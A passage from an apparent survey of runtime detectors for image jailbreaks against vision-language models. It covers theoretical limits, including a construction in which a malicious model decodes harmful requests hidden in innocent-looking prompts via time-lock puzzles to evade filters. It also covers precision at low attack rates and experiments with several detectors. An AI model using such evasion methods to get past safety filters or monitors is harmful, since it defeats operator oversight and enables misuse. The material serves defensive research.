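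Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved a converse, that anyone with a classifier robust at ε/2 can build a detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust.

Searching every image within ε/2 is infeasible in practice, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, more than of computing power, has held back robust classifiers. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any in existence, either its designers have unknowingly made a major breakthrough or their test was too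 weak.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He estimated an upper limit on each detector's robust error by adding its false-positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. One detector for small colour photographs had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies that it handled at least 56% of images correctly under attack. The best known classifier handled only 10% correctly at half the distance. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best known one. Most of the designers had tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

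Results for detectors with mathematically proven robustness match the theorem much better. One classifier was provably correct on 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255, and a detector provably reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. This suggests that the option to reject an image roughly doubles the size of change a defence can handle, with little other benefit.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a vision-language model (VLM) that writes free text. Its proof gives the original image the label of a nearby one, which works only if there is one correct label, but a VLM can describe the same photograph in many acceptable ways. The proof also needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover images that an attacker can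 change without limit.

We can treat an image jailbreak as a classification problem by asking only whether the model should refuse. If the written request is plainly harmful by itself, a classifier can ignore the image and judge the text, so changing the pixels won't affect it. The theorem then gives no reason to think that detection is hard. Detection is hard when the harm depends on the image, for example when a user asks how to build the object shown. The classifier then has to interpret the image correctly under attack, a problem researchers have struggled with for over a decade.

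The check is still useful for VLM detectors, but it requires an error rate against the worst image within a stated distance. An AUROC on a few known attacks, like the perfect scores Liang and colleagues report, does not provide that error rate. Tramèr left out detectors whose only published result was such a summary score, because no useful bound follows from it.

### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

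A defence can also try to give a good answer in spite of the attack. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) call this mitigation and compare it with detection in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. They model each defence as a game in which a trainer produces a model and gives it to an attacker, the attacker sends back an input, and a defender responds. Both kinds of defence may flag ordinary inputs only rarely. Detection succeeds if the defender flags every input on which the original model would be wrong. Mitigation succeeds if the defender either flags or correctly answers every input, possibly by using a different model.

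For classification, a defender who can mitigate attacks can also detect them, and vice versa. To detect attacks, the defender runs the mitigation method and compares its answers with the original model's. The defender raises an alarm if the answers often disagree, and if they mostly agree, the original answers are mostly right. Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one is efficient, and it doesn't require a limit on how far the attacker can change the input.

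The comparison fails when a task has many correct answers. Two good models will usually write different descriptions of the same photograph, so a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly everything. Detectors that compare several replies, such as JailGuard, therefore have to measure differences in meaning, for instance whether only some of the replies are refusals, and their reliability depends on how well they do this.

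Gluch and Goldwasser then prove that mitigation can be possible even when detection is impossible. They construct an artificial task in which inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to an input at level k is itself a valid input at level k + ⌊√k⌋ or higher. A model trained on K examples can handle inputs up to about level K. An attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model's answers back to it until the model fails. For K = 10,000 this takes about 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the hard input so that it looks like any other encrypted input, which makes detection impossible.

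The attacker can only find inputs slightly harder than those the model can handle. With K = 10,000, the hardest input the attacker can reach is at about level 10,100. A defender who collects new examples in proportion to √K, here roughly 1% of the original training set, can build a slightly stronger model and answer correctly without knowing whether the input was an attack.

The proof assumes an honest trainer and three secure cryptographic tools: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and digital signatures that nobody can forge. It shows that, for at least one generative task, mitigation is possible and detection is not. That task consists of signatures and proofs, and the proof gives no reason to think that describing photographs or refusing harmful requests has the same structure. The result is a reason not to assume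 that detection is always possible, and to consider defences that change how the model answers.

Defenders also have a theorem in their favour. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 method by Goldwasser and colleagues that looks for two classifiers that both fit the training data but disagree about the new inputs, and abstains where they disagree. It works against arbitrary inputs, with no limit on how much an attacker perturbs them. But it is limited to classification, assumes that the correct classifier belongs to a known family, and needs more training data the more complex that family is. Gluch and Goldwasser add that the method has to examine large batches of inputs together. It gives no useful guarantee to an operator who must judge a single image for a model with billions of parameters.

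### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Many companies place a small, fast model in front of a larger one to screen requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that such a filter can fail completely if the large model is malicious and the filter cannot examine its internals.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The usual version squares a starting number r t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77 = 7 × 11. Someone who knows only n has to do all ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, ending at 16. Knowing the two primes allows a shortcut: replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and compute 2^4 = 16.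 A real puzzle uses far more squarings and an n too large for anyone to factor. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result.

An attacker can hide a harmful request by encrypting it so that the solution to such a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then generates a prompt with a language model, but replaces the random numbers the model normally uses to choose each word with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Because both look random, the resulting text looks like an innocent prompt. The malicious model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On nearly all other prompts, it behaves like the model it replaced. A filter that runs much faster than the malicious model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

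The theorem requires that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in, that harmful requests are rare among all possible requests, and that the filter is substantially faster than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. These versions apply even to slower filters, as long as the filter cannot break the encryption.

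The paper concludes more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Marinov and Fitzgerald, in their notes on a lecture by Gluch, draw a narrower conclusion. They write that every honest model has a malicious replacement that can evade the filter, but that this does not show an attacker could do the same with a particular honest model. They add that the theorem does not settle what a filter as powerful as the model could do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in which the thieves took more than $60 million.

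For image jailbreaks, the theorem matters most to a company that runs weights from a source it doesn't trust. An image has plenty of room for random-looking data, so a similar construction would probably work with pixels. An optimised perturbation against an honestly trained VLM is a different kind of attack, because the model contains no hidden routine for solving puzzles and the attacker exploits unintended weaknesses. A detector that reads the VLM's own activations also falls outside the theorem, because it can use the results of the model's full computation while adding little computation of its own. A lightweight check on the pixels alone is closer to the kind of filter in the proof, but the proof does not show that such a check must fail against gradient-based attacks.

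Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem about checking the answer. For any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm under which all of the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model did. The standard of harm can be very hard to apply, as with their example of a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. They accept that an output filter is simple to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in clear instructions for making a bomb. Most requests in tests of image jailbreaks are of this more recognisable kind.

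### Is there a trade-off between success and stealth?

An attack image has to affect the model, so it may also have to differ measurably from ordinary images. In *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to derive this trade-off between affecting the model and resembling ordinary images for vision-language models (VLMs). They use Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing an unknown quantity from incomplete information.

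Suppose that an attacker has in mind one of N possible harmful responses, X, and that the model must produce it from a text and an image. Let H(X) be the uncertainty about X in bits, and let I be the number of bits that the text and image together provide about it. The probability of failure is then at least

(H(X) − I − 1) / log₂ N.

Kao and colleagues use a list of 1,730 banned words and phrases as an example, which makes log₂ N about 10.8. If H(X) is 10 bits and the input supplies 4 of them, the attack must fail at least 46% of the time. If the input supplies 8 bits, the minimum failure rate drops to 9%.

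This part of the argument is sound, but the proof doesn't support the claim about stealth. Kao and colleagues measure stealth as the difference in entropy, or randomness of pixel brightness, between two regions of an image. They claim that minimising this gap also minimises the information I. Their proof sets an upper limit on I that depends on the total entropy of the two regions, and a smaller gap doesn't imply a smaller total. Two regions with 7 bits each have no gap and a total of 14, while regions with 8 and 4 bits have a gap of 4 and a total of only 12. Even a lower upper limit wouldn't necessarily mean a lower I.

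Fano's inequality also sets no minimum on how unusual a universal jailbreak image must look to work. The attacker uses the same image with every request, so all the information about which harmful answer the attacker wants comes from the written request. The image only has to stop the model from refusing.

The experiments do not show a clear trade-off either. Kao and colleagues used the entropy gap as a detector and built an attack to avoid it, in which an image generator works readable text into a natural-looking picture. The detector had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 on HADES, an existing attack that combines text with altered images, but only 0.45 to 0.62 on their new attack. On the open model LLaVA-1.5, the new attack succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 37% for FigStep, 36% for the optimised images of Qi and colleagues, and 34% with no attack. The stealthy images did no worse than the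 others, though none of these attacks raised the success rate much. On Google's Gemini, HADES succeeded 25% of the time and the new attack 17%. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, since the two attacks differ in many ways besides stealth. Apart from the comparison with Qi and colleagues, these tests used images containing text, so they provide little evidence about optimised perturbations.

A simpler trade-off holds for every kind of attack image. Suppose that, for the same set of harmful requests, attack images produce a harmful answer 80% of the time and ordinary images do so 5% of the time. A defender who runs the model and can reliably recognise a harmful answer then has a detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The attacker cannot remove this 75-point difference by disguising the image, because the difference is the effect of the attack. The "false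 positives" are answers that the operator would want to block anyway.

Anyone who can generate the answer and judge it correctly can therefore, in principle, always detect a successful image jailbreak. There is no comparable guarantee that the attack will leave a trace in the image or the activations that a practical detector can find.

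## What a runtime detector would have to achieve

Schaeffer and colleagues recommended detecting image jailbreaks but did not say how well a detector would have to perform. The required performance depends heavily on how rare attacks are and on what the operator does after an alarm.

### Who runs the model

A detector is useful only when someone other than the attacker runs the model. Whom it protects then depends on who supplies the image.

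| Who runs the model | Who supplies the attack image | What a detector can do |
|---|---|---|
| A company that hosts it | A customer | Protect the model from misuse |
| A company, or a user on their own computer | A third party | Protect the user from a planted image |
| The attacker, after downloading the weights | The attacker | Nothing, because the attacker can remove it |

The last row matters most for open models. A developer could ship a detector with the weights or train one into the network, but anyone who holds the weights can delete the code or retrain the network. A detector therefore can't make it safe to publish a model that could do serious harm. It can still protect an honest user who downloads the model to read web pages, because that user has no reason to switch the detector off.

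A company that builds an app on someone else's model usually can't read the model's activations. Azov and colleagues suggest that such a company could run each input through a small open model first and read that model's activations, but they did not test this. Since image jailbreaks often fail to transfer between models, an image optimized to jailbreak the main model might produce ordinary activations in the small one.

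### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million images a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the attacks but also about 500,000 harmless images, so only one alarm in about 5,300 is real. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes at lower false-positive rates, if the detector still flags 95 attacks.

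| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 105,000 | 95 | 50% |

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate it as

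precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. For half the alarms to be real, the true-positive rate must be (1 − π)/π times the false-positive rate. In the example, that is about 100,000 times. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would hardly help, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

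Some existing detectors for related attacks are far from this ratio. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates prompt injection detectors, one of which had a precision of 89% when one input in ten was an attack, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000. These figures imply that its true-positive rate was about 75 times its false-positive rate. If one input in 100,000 were an attack, fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real.

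Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that check records of AI agents' tool use for signs of hijacking. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. They also reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

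The detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless input it receives. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% when all of them were difficult cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar problem with text filters, which wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one benchmark and 26% of the harder chemistry questions in another. Even when the average false-alarm rate is low, one group of users can therefore get most of the false alarms. For an image detector, that group might be people who upload medical scans or grainy photographs.

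An operator can make the problem easier by checking only requests where an attack could do serious damage. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against fake audio and video, because attacks make up a larger share of such requests. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million images come with requests that could lead to a payment or another risky action, and 90 of the 100 attacks are among them. If the operator checks only these images, the other ten attacks go unchecked, but a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,200 is enough for half the alarms to be real.

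### Two checks in sequence

An operator can also run a check that uses little compute on every image, and a more intensive one only on the images the first check flags. Suppose the first check flags 99% of attacks and 5% of harmless images, which sends about 500,000 images to the second check. If the second check flags 96% of the attacks it receives and one in 5,000 of the harmless images, the service ends up with 95 real alarms and 100 false ones. If the second check uses 100 times as much compute as the first, the average compute per image is about six times that of the first check, compared with 100 times if the second check ran on every image.

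The second check has to achieve its false-positive rate on harmless images that the first check wrongly flagged. This is harder than on ordinary images, because whatever made a photograph look suspicious the first time may do so again. If the second check wrongly flags one in 100 of these images, the service gets 5,000 false alarms a day. An attacker also needs to get past only one of the two checks, since an image that passes the first never reaches the second. The first check should therefore have a low threshold for flagging images.

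*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for text at Anthropic. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, reads the protected model's activations while the model writes its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal and used about 40 times less compute than running a single large classifier on everything. The probe and the separate classifier also ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did. This suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, which helps when one checks the other's alarms.

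A rate of 0.05% would still mean 5,000 alarms a day in the example, although some of the requests the system flagged may have been real attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system with two thresholds. The probe classifies requests that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies the rest. Moving the thresholds closer together makes the system cheaper to run but leaves more decisions to the probe.

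### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC equals the true-positive rate averaged over every possible false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm per 100,000 images uses only the first hundred-thousandth of that range. A detector could miss every attack at that operating point and still have an AUROC of 0.99999. A detector that flags half of all attacks with no false alarms, and scores the other half no differently from harmless images, has an AUROC of only 0.75, but it would be far more useful to this service.

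Real detectors have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a language model's activations or gradients to find text jailbreaks. One of them, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks against Llama 2. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it flagged only 11.4% of the attacks. A slightly lower threshold raised the measured false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and flagged all of the attacks, because their scores were bunched just below the original threshold.

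Tehabsim and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 1%. At that limit, none of the four detectors flagged more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any of the four language models they tested. Ranking the detectors by AUROC also put some of them in the wrong order. On Llama 2, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.574 for a simple check for improbable text. Yet at the 1% limit, MTK flagged 12.5% of attacks and the simple check flagged 17%. The exact figures might not carry over to images, and the researchers had to adapt some detectors to models their designers had not used, but the AUROC has the same weakness for any type of input.

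A report on a detector should state the true-positive rate for each kind of attack separately, at the false-positive rate an operator would use. The average can be high even if the detector misses one kind completely, and an attacker who finds out will use that kind.

### How large a test has to be

Demonstrating a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless images. If a detector's false-positive rate is p, the probability that it flags none of n harmless images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when p is above about 3/n, so a test with no false alarms rules out those rates at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers need about 300,000 harmless images with no false alarms, or about 474,000 with one.

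Azov and colleagues tested their activation-based detector, SALLIE, on 460 harmless images. Some versions raised no false alarms, but the researchers calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, which would mean 80,000 false alarms a day in the example. The test was too small to rule out that rate, but it isn't evidence that SALLIE performs that badly.

The test images also have to resemble the service's real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. At that threshold, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the language model. One version of SALLIE, with a threshold that allowed at most one false alarm on 1,000 harmless images, raised 49 on the 460 new ones. Closely related images also add little to the test, so 300,000 frames from a few hundred videos would not be enough.

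A large service can solve much of this problem by running the detector on live traffic without acting on the alarms. The share of images it flags sets an upper limit on its false-positive rate, because some of the flagged images may be real attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the service in the example would get about 100 false alarms and 95 real ones a day, so the flagged share would be about twice the false-positive rate. To measure the rate itself, the operator would have to check which alarms were false.

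Missed attacks are much harder to count, because nobody knows which of the unflagged images were attacks. Researchers have to estimate the true-positive rate from attacks they make themselves. If a detector flags 95 of 100 such attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. A larger test would narrow this range, but the result would still apply only to attacks like those tested, not to new methods.

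### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If a detector flags each attack with a probability of 95%, and the attempts are independent, it flags 20 in a row with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The attacker therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one image past the detector. To have a 95% chance of flagging all 20 images, it would need a true-positive rate of about 99.7%.

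Real attempts are not independent. The same image with the same request usually gets the same score, and 20 images made by one method may all fail for the same reason. But an attacker who can see which images get through can use that information to make the next one. An image that gets past the detector still has to jailbreak the model.

The attacker may not get 20 attempts, because the operator can close an account after an alarm. If the operator does this after the first alarm, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting an image through on each account, so they will need 20 accounts on average. This is a strong deterrent if opening an account requires a payment card or proof of identity, but a weak one if accounts are free and anonymous.

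Such a strict rule is fair only if false alarms are very rare. A person who sends 1,000 harmless images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the false-positive rate is 0.1%, but only about 1% if the rate is 1 in 105,000. Waiting for a third alarm would protect most honest users, but it would raise the attacker's chance of success per account from 5% to 14%. It also would not help someone whose photographs all share the feature that triggers the detector.

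Closing accounts does not stop a planted image, because the account that sends it belongs to the victim. A single planted image can also reach thousands of people. If the detector misses it once, it will probably miss it for most of them, so one missed image can harm many people.

### Delay and computing cost

A check that runs before the model answers adds to the user's wait. The table gives measured delays for four detectors. The last column is an estimate of how many images a service would be checking at any moment if 10 million arrived evenly over a day.

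| Detector | What it does | Time per image | Images being checked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response profiles | Runs the visual encoder on four versions of the image | 29 ms | 3 |
| HiddenDetect | Reads activations | 420 ms | 50 |
| SALLIE | Reads activations and compares them with stored examples | 0.5–2.0 s (partial) | 60–240 |
| JailGuard | Generates and compares eight answers | 13 s | 1,500 |

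The figures come from different hardware and models, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed the response-profile detector on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre processor. Checking only the original image instead of four versions reduced the delay to 13 ms. Azov and colleagues timed SALLIE on four smaller NVIDIA L4 processors, excluding the visual encoder and the transfer of data between processors. They measured about 13 seconds for their reproduction of JailGuard, which sent its requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Another implementation could be faster, since the eight answers don't depend on each other.

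Most of SALLIE's delay comes from searching its stored examples, which took 1.0 of the 1.2 seconds on Gemma 3. Azov and colleagues found that compressing each layer's activations to 64 numbers cut the search to less than 0.05 seconds with almost the same accuracy. The remaining time is spent running the language model over the input, which the model has to do anyway before it can answer. An operator might be able to use the same computation for both detection and answering.

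A linear probe avoids the search. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many. The probe in their system also runs while the model writes, so the user doesn't have to wait for a verdict before the answer begins.

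A 13-second delay on every image would be unacceptable for most chat services. It might be acceptable for the few images that a faster check has already flagged, or for an agent about to transfer money.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator can refuse a flagged request, try to clean the image, or escalate the case to a more resource-intensive check or a person. This choice affects how many false alarms are acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the general point that acceptable precision depends on the downsides of intervening and the harm it prevents.

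Refusal is simple and stops the attack if the alarm is real, but it denies service to an honest user if the alarm is false. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the service in the example wrongly refuses about 105 requests for every attack it stops. That may be worthwhile if the attack would have helped someone build a weapon, but probably not if it would only have produced an insult. For many uses, a reasonable target is therefore that half of all alarms are real, but a detector for severe harms may be worth using even if it misses that target.

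Cleaning means compressing, blurring or redrawing the image before the model sees it. A false alarm then reduces image quality somewhat instead of denying the user an answer, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. But cleaning can make small print unreadable, and it may not remove an attack designed to survive it. The operator could also discard the image and answer only the text, which removes any attack in the pixels but is useless if the question is about the image.

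Human review works only if there are few alarms. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each one, 500,000 alarms a day would take more than 4,000 hours, 10,000 would take 83 hours, and 190 would take about an hour and a half. A reviewer may not be able to see an optimised perturbation, so the operator should also show them the request and the model's answer. When the model is an agent acting for a user, the operator can instead pause the agent and ask the user to confirm the next step.

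A detector would be good enough for a particular service if it met these criteria:

- **Control:** someone other than the attacker runs the model and the detector.
- **False alarms:** the false-positive rate on the service's own traffic is low enough for the planned response. With one attack per 100,000 images, half the alarms are real at a rate of about 1 in 105,000.
- **Evidence:** the test includes enough harmless images to support that rate, which means at least three divided by the rate, and reports difficult kinds of image separately.
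- **Detection:** the true-positive rate is high at the same threshold for every kind of attack the operator wants to stop, including attacks computed against the model and the detector together.
- **Persistence:** an attacker is unlikely to succeed within the number of attempts the operator allows.
- **Speed:** the check finishes before the answer or action can do harm, at a cost the operator can afford for every image.

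## Detection experiments on the image and the answer

An operator without access to a VLM's activations can still run a detector on the image, the user's request and the model's answer. Researchers have tried pixel statistics, the output of a visual encoder, comparisons with cleaned or altered copies of the image, and checks on the answer. In their designers' own tests, many of these detectors have an AUROC above 0.9. But the attack images vary a lot from test to test, and some only make a model describe a picture wrongly rather than jailbreak it.

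### Pixel and frequency statistics

The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form the fine detail. Most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies. An optimised perturbation usually looks like fine noise, so it may change the balance between low and high frequencies even when a person can't see it.

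FeatureLens, a detector by Yang and colleagues, reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, two measure edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier with at most about 30,000 parameters uses these numbers to decide whether the image is an attack.

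Yang and colleagues tested it on jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' attack. For each of four perturbation budgets, they used 500 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and 500 attacked ones. They kept a fifth of the images, about 200 per budget, for testing.

| Largest change per colour value | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
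| Accuracy | 86.8% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Fainter perturbations are harder to detect. The detector ranks 7% of pairs in the wrong order when the attack is limited to 16/255, compared with 1.3% when the attack has no limit. This is expected because a perturbation's energy grows with the square of its size. A change of 16/255 has a sixteenth of the energy of a change of 64/255, but the detector must distinguish it from the same natural detail.

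Yang and colleagues did not test any perturbation as faint as 8/255, which would have a quarter of the energy of one at 16/255. Their experiment therefore leaves out the faintest perturbations known to work, such as Bailey and colleagues' images at 4/255 and 8/255.

The accuracy at 16/255 is also too low for a large service. If the errors were evenly divided between attacks and harmless images, the false-positive rate would be about 13%. At that rate, the service in the earlier example, which receives 10 million images a day, would have 1.3 million false alarms a day. The rate could be higher on screenshots, scans or grainy photographs, since all the harmless images came from ImageNet.

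Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a simple linear classifier can separate attack images from clean ones, but it covers only one clean image and its attacked version at a time. The proof constructs a boundary between the two images' features, which is possible for any two different points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and the proof doesn't show that one exists, so the support for FeatureLens comes from the experiments.

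Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, get a similar result with only two frequency measurements, which don't require training a classifier. The first is the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy, and the second uses entropy to measure how evenly the image's energy is spread over all frequencies. They tested these on 200 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 200 jailbreak images, also made with Qi and colleagues' method. The energy ratio had an AUROC of 0.65, the entropy measure 0.84, and the average of the two 0.87.

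Yang and colleagues expect a perturbation to add high-frequency energy to an image, whereas Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on image classifiers reduced it. Both could be right about different attacks. If so, a fixed rule that flags only increases or only decreases could fail on an attack that its designers haven't tried.

### The output of the visual encoder

DE-FIVE also uses the visual encoder. It makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99% of it hidden, and runs the encoder on all of them. It then calculates

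r(image) = average output for the masked copies − output for the whole image.

The detector scores each image by how closely the direction of this vector matches that of the average r of 32 known attack images. A higher score means a more suspicious image. On the same 400 images, the score had an AUROC of 0.929 with the encoder of LLaVA-1.6, an open VLM.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the content of an ordinary image survives masking, while the effect of a perturbation averages out. But with 99% of the image hidden, little of either can survive. The average for the masked copies is probably similar for most images. If so, r mainly reflects the encoder's output for the whole image, and the score would measure how closely an image resembles known attacks, which may not help detect a new kind.

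The full detector combines the two scores:

final score = α × frequency score + (1 − α) × encoder score.

With α = 0.1, the AUROC on jailbreak images was 0.952 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.960 for Phi-3, an open VLM from Microsoft. However, Zhong and colleagues chose the α that gave the best results on the tests they report. They used 0.2 for a different attack, in which a third party plants an image that slants the model's answers, for example towards a political view or spam. An operator doesn't know in advance which attack to expect, and with α = 0.2 the AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 jailbreaks falls to 0.930, almost the same as for the encoder score alone. Using 64 known attack images instead of 32 raised the encoder score's AUROC to 0.950 without any frequency measurements, so the evidence that combining the two helps is weak.

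*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an image's encoder output lies from those of ordinary images. The simplest version finds the ten images in a batch of 64 or 128 ordinary ones whose outputs are closest to the new image's and averages their distances from it, and a large average suggests an attack.

Another version uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how the distances compare with each other. If the k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to rₖ, and the farthest of them is at r_max, then

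LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_max)].

LID is about 1.4 when a typical neighbour is half as far away as the farthest one, and about 9.5 when it is nine-tenths as far away. An image far from the ordinary images is about equally far from all of them, so its LID is high. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried a statistical measure that gives extra weight to directions in which ordinary images vary little, and another that estimates how densely ordinary images cluster around the new one.

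The tests used attacks that make a model mislabel an image or match it with the wrong caption, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For one version of CLIP, a widely used model that encodes images and text separately, the ten-neighbour check had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on five image collections. But a threshold that caught 95% of the images from one attack on ImageNet also flagged 1.6% of ordinary images, which would mean about 160,000 false alarms a day in the example.

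Detection is much worse when the attack targets a later stage of the model. ALBEF, another model in the study, has an additional network that combines the encoded image and text. On ImageNet, the ten-neighbour check's AUROC fell from 0.986 when the attack targeted the image encoder's output to 0.519, close to guessing, when it targeted the combined output. The best of the four measures reached only 0.814 against the second attack. On a similar model called TCL, the ten-neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.33 to 0.34 in two caption-matching tests, which means it usually rated attacks as less suspicious than ordinary images.

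An attack designed to move the image encoder's output will show up as a large distance there. A jailbreak also targets the language model's answer, which comes later. It only has to move the encoder's output in a way that changes that answer, and the movement could be small. Zhong and colleagues did find a signal in the encoder on real jailbreak images, but they used known attacks for comparison.

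Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, but the measured distances are better evidence. They treat ordinary encoder outputs as lying close to a curved surface and assume that the attacker pushes the output as far as possible from the ordinary distribution. They conclude that attacked images will on average be farther from ordinary ones. However, a jailbreak attacker doesn't aim to maximize that distance. Distance from the surface also doesn't guarantee distance from other images, since two ordinary images can be far apart along the surface.

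### A cleaned or regenerated copy

A detector can also make its own version of the image and check whether anything important has changed. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, do this with a detector called CIDER. They start from the observation that the encoder places jailbreak images closer to harmful requests than ordinary photographs. The raw similarity varies too much from request to request to be useful, so CIDER measures how much it falls when a neural network removes noise from the image:

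similarity(request, original image) − similarity(request, denoised image).

CIDER denoises the image in 350 small steps and checks this difference after every 50. If the difference exceeds a threshold at any check, CIDER refuses the request. The checks don't require running the protected model.

Xu and colleagues paired 160 harmful requests with Qi and colleagues' attack images to make 800 pairs, and CIDER flagged 79.7% of them. It flagged 93.9% of another 800 pairs that used images from ImgJP, the attack of Niu and colleagues. With CIDER, the success rate of Qi and colleagues' images fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. But the first 800 pairs included only five images per request. If those were the same five throughout, as in the researchers' preliminary experiments, the test covered only five attack images.

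Denoising was more useful for detecting an attack than for removing it, because many harmful requests still succeeded with the denoised images. When Xu and colleagues had the model answer using the denoised image instead of refusing, ordinary performance hardly suffered, but most of the protection disappeared.

CIDER's threshold was meant to let 95% of ordinary images pass, but scores on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, fell by about 30%. If refusals explain the whole drop, CIDER refused about three in ten ordinary questions instead of the intended one in 20.

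The likely reason is that Xu and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests. In normal use, people ask about something in the picture. Denoising blurs that object, which lowers the similarity and makes the request look like an attack. An operator would have to set the threshold using harmless questions as well as harmless images.

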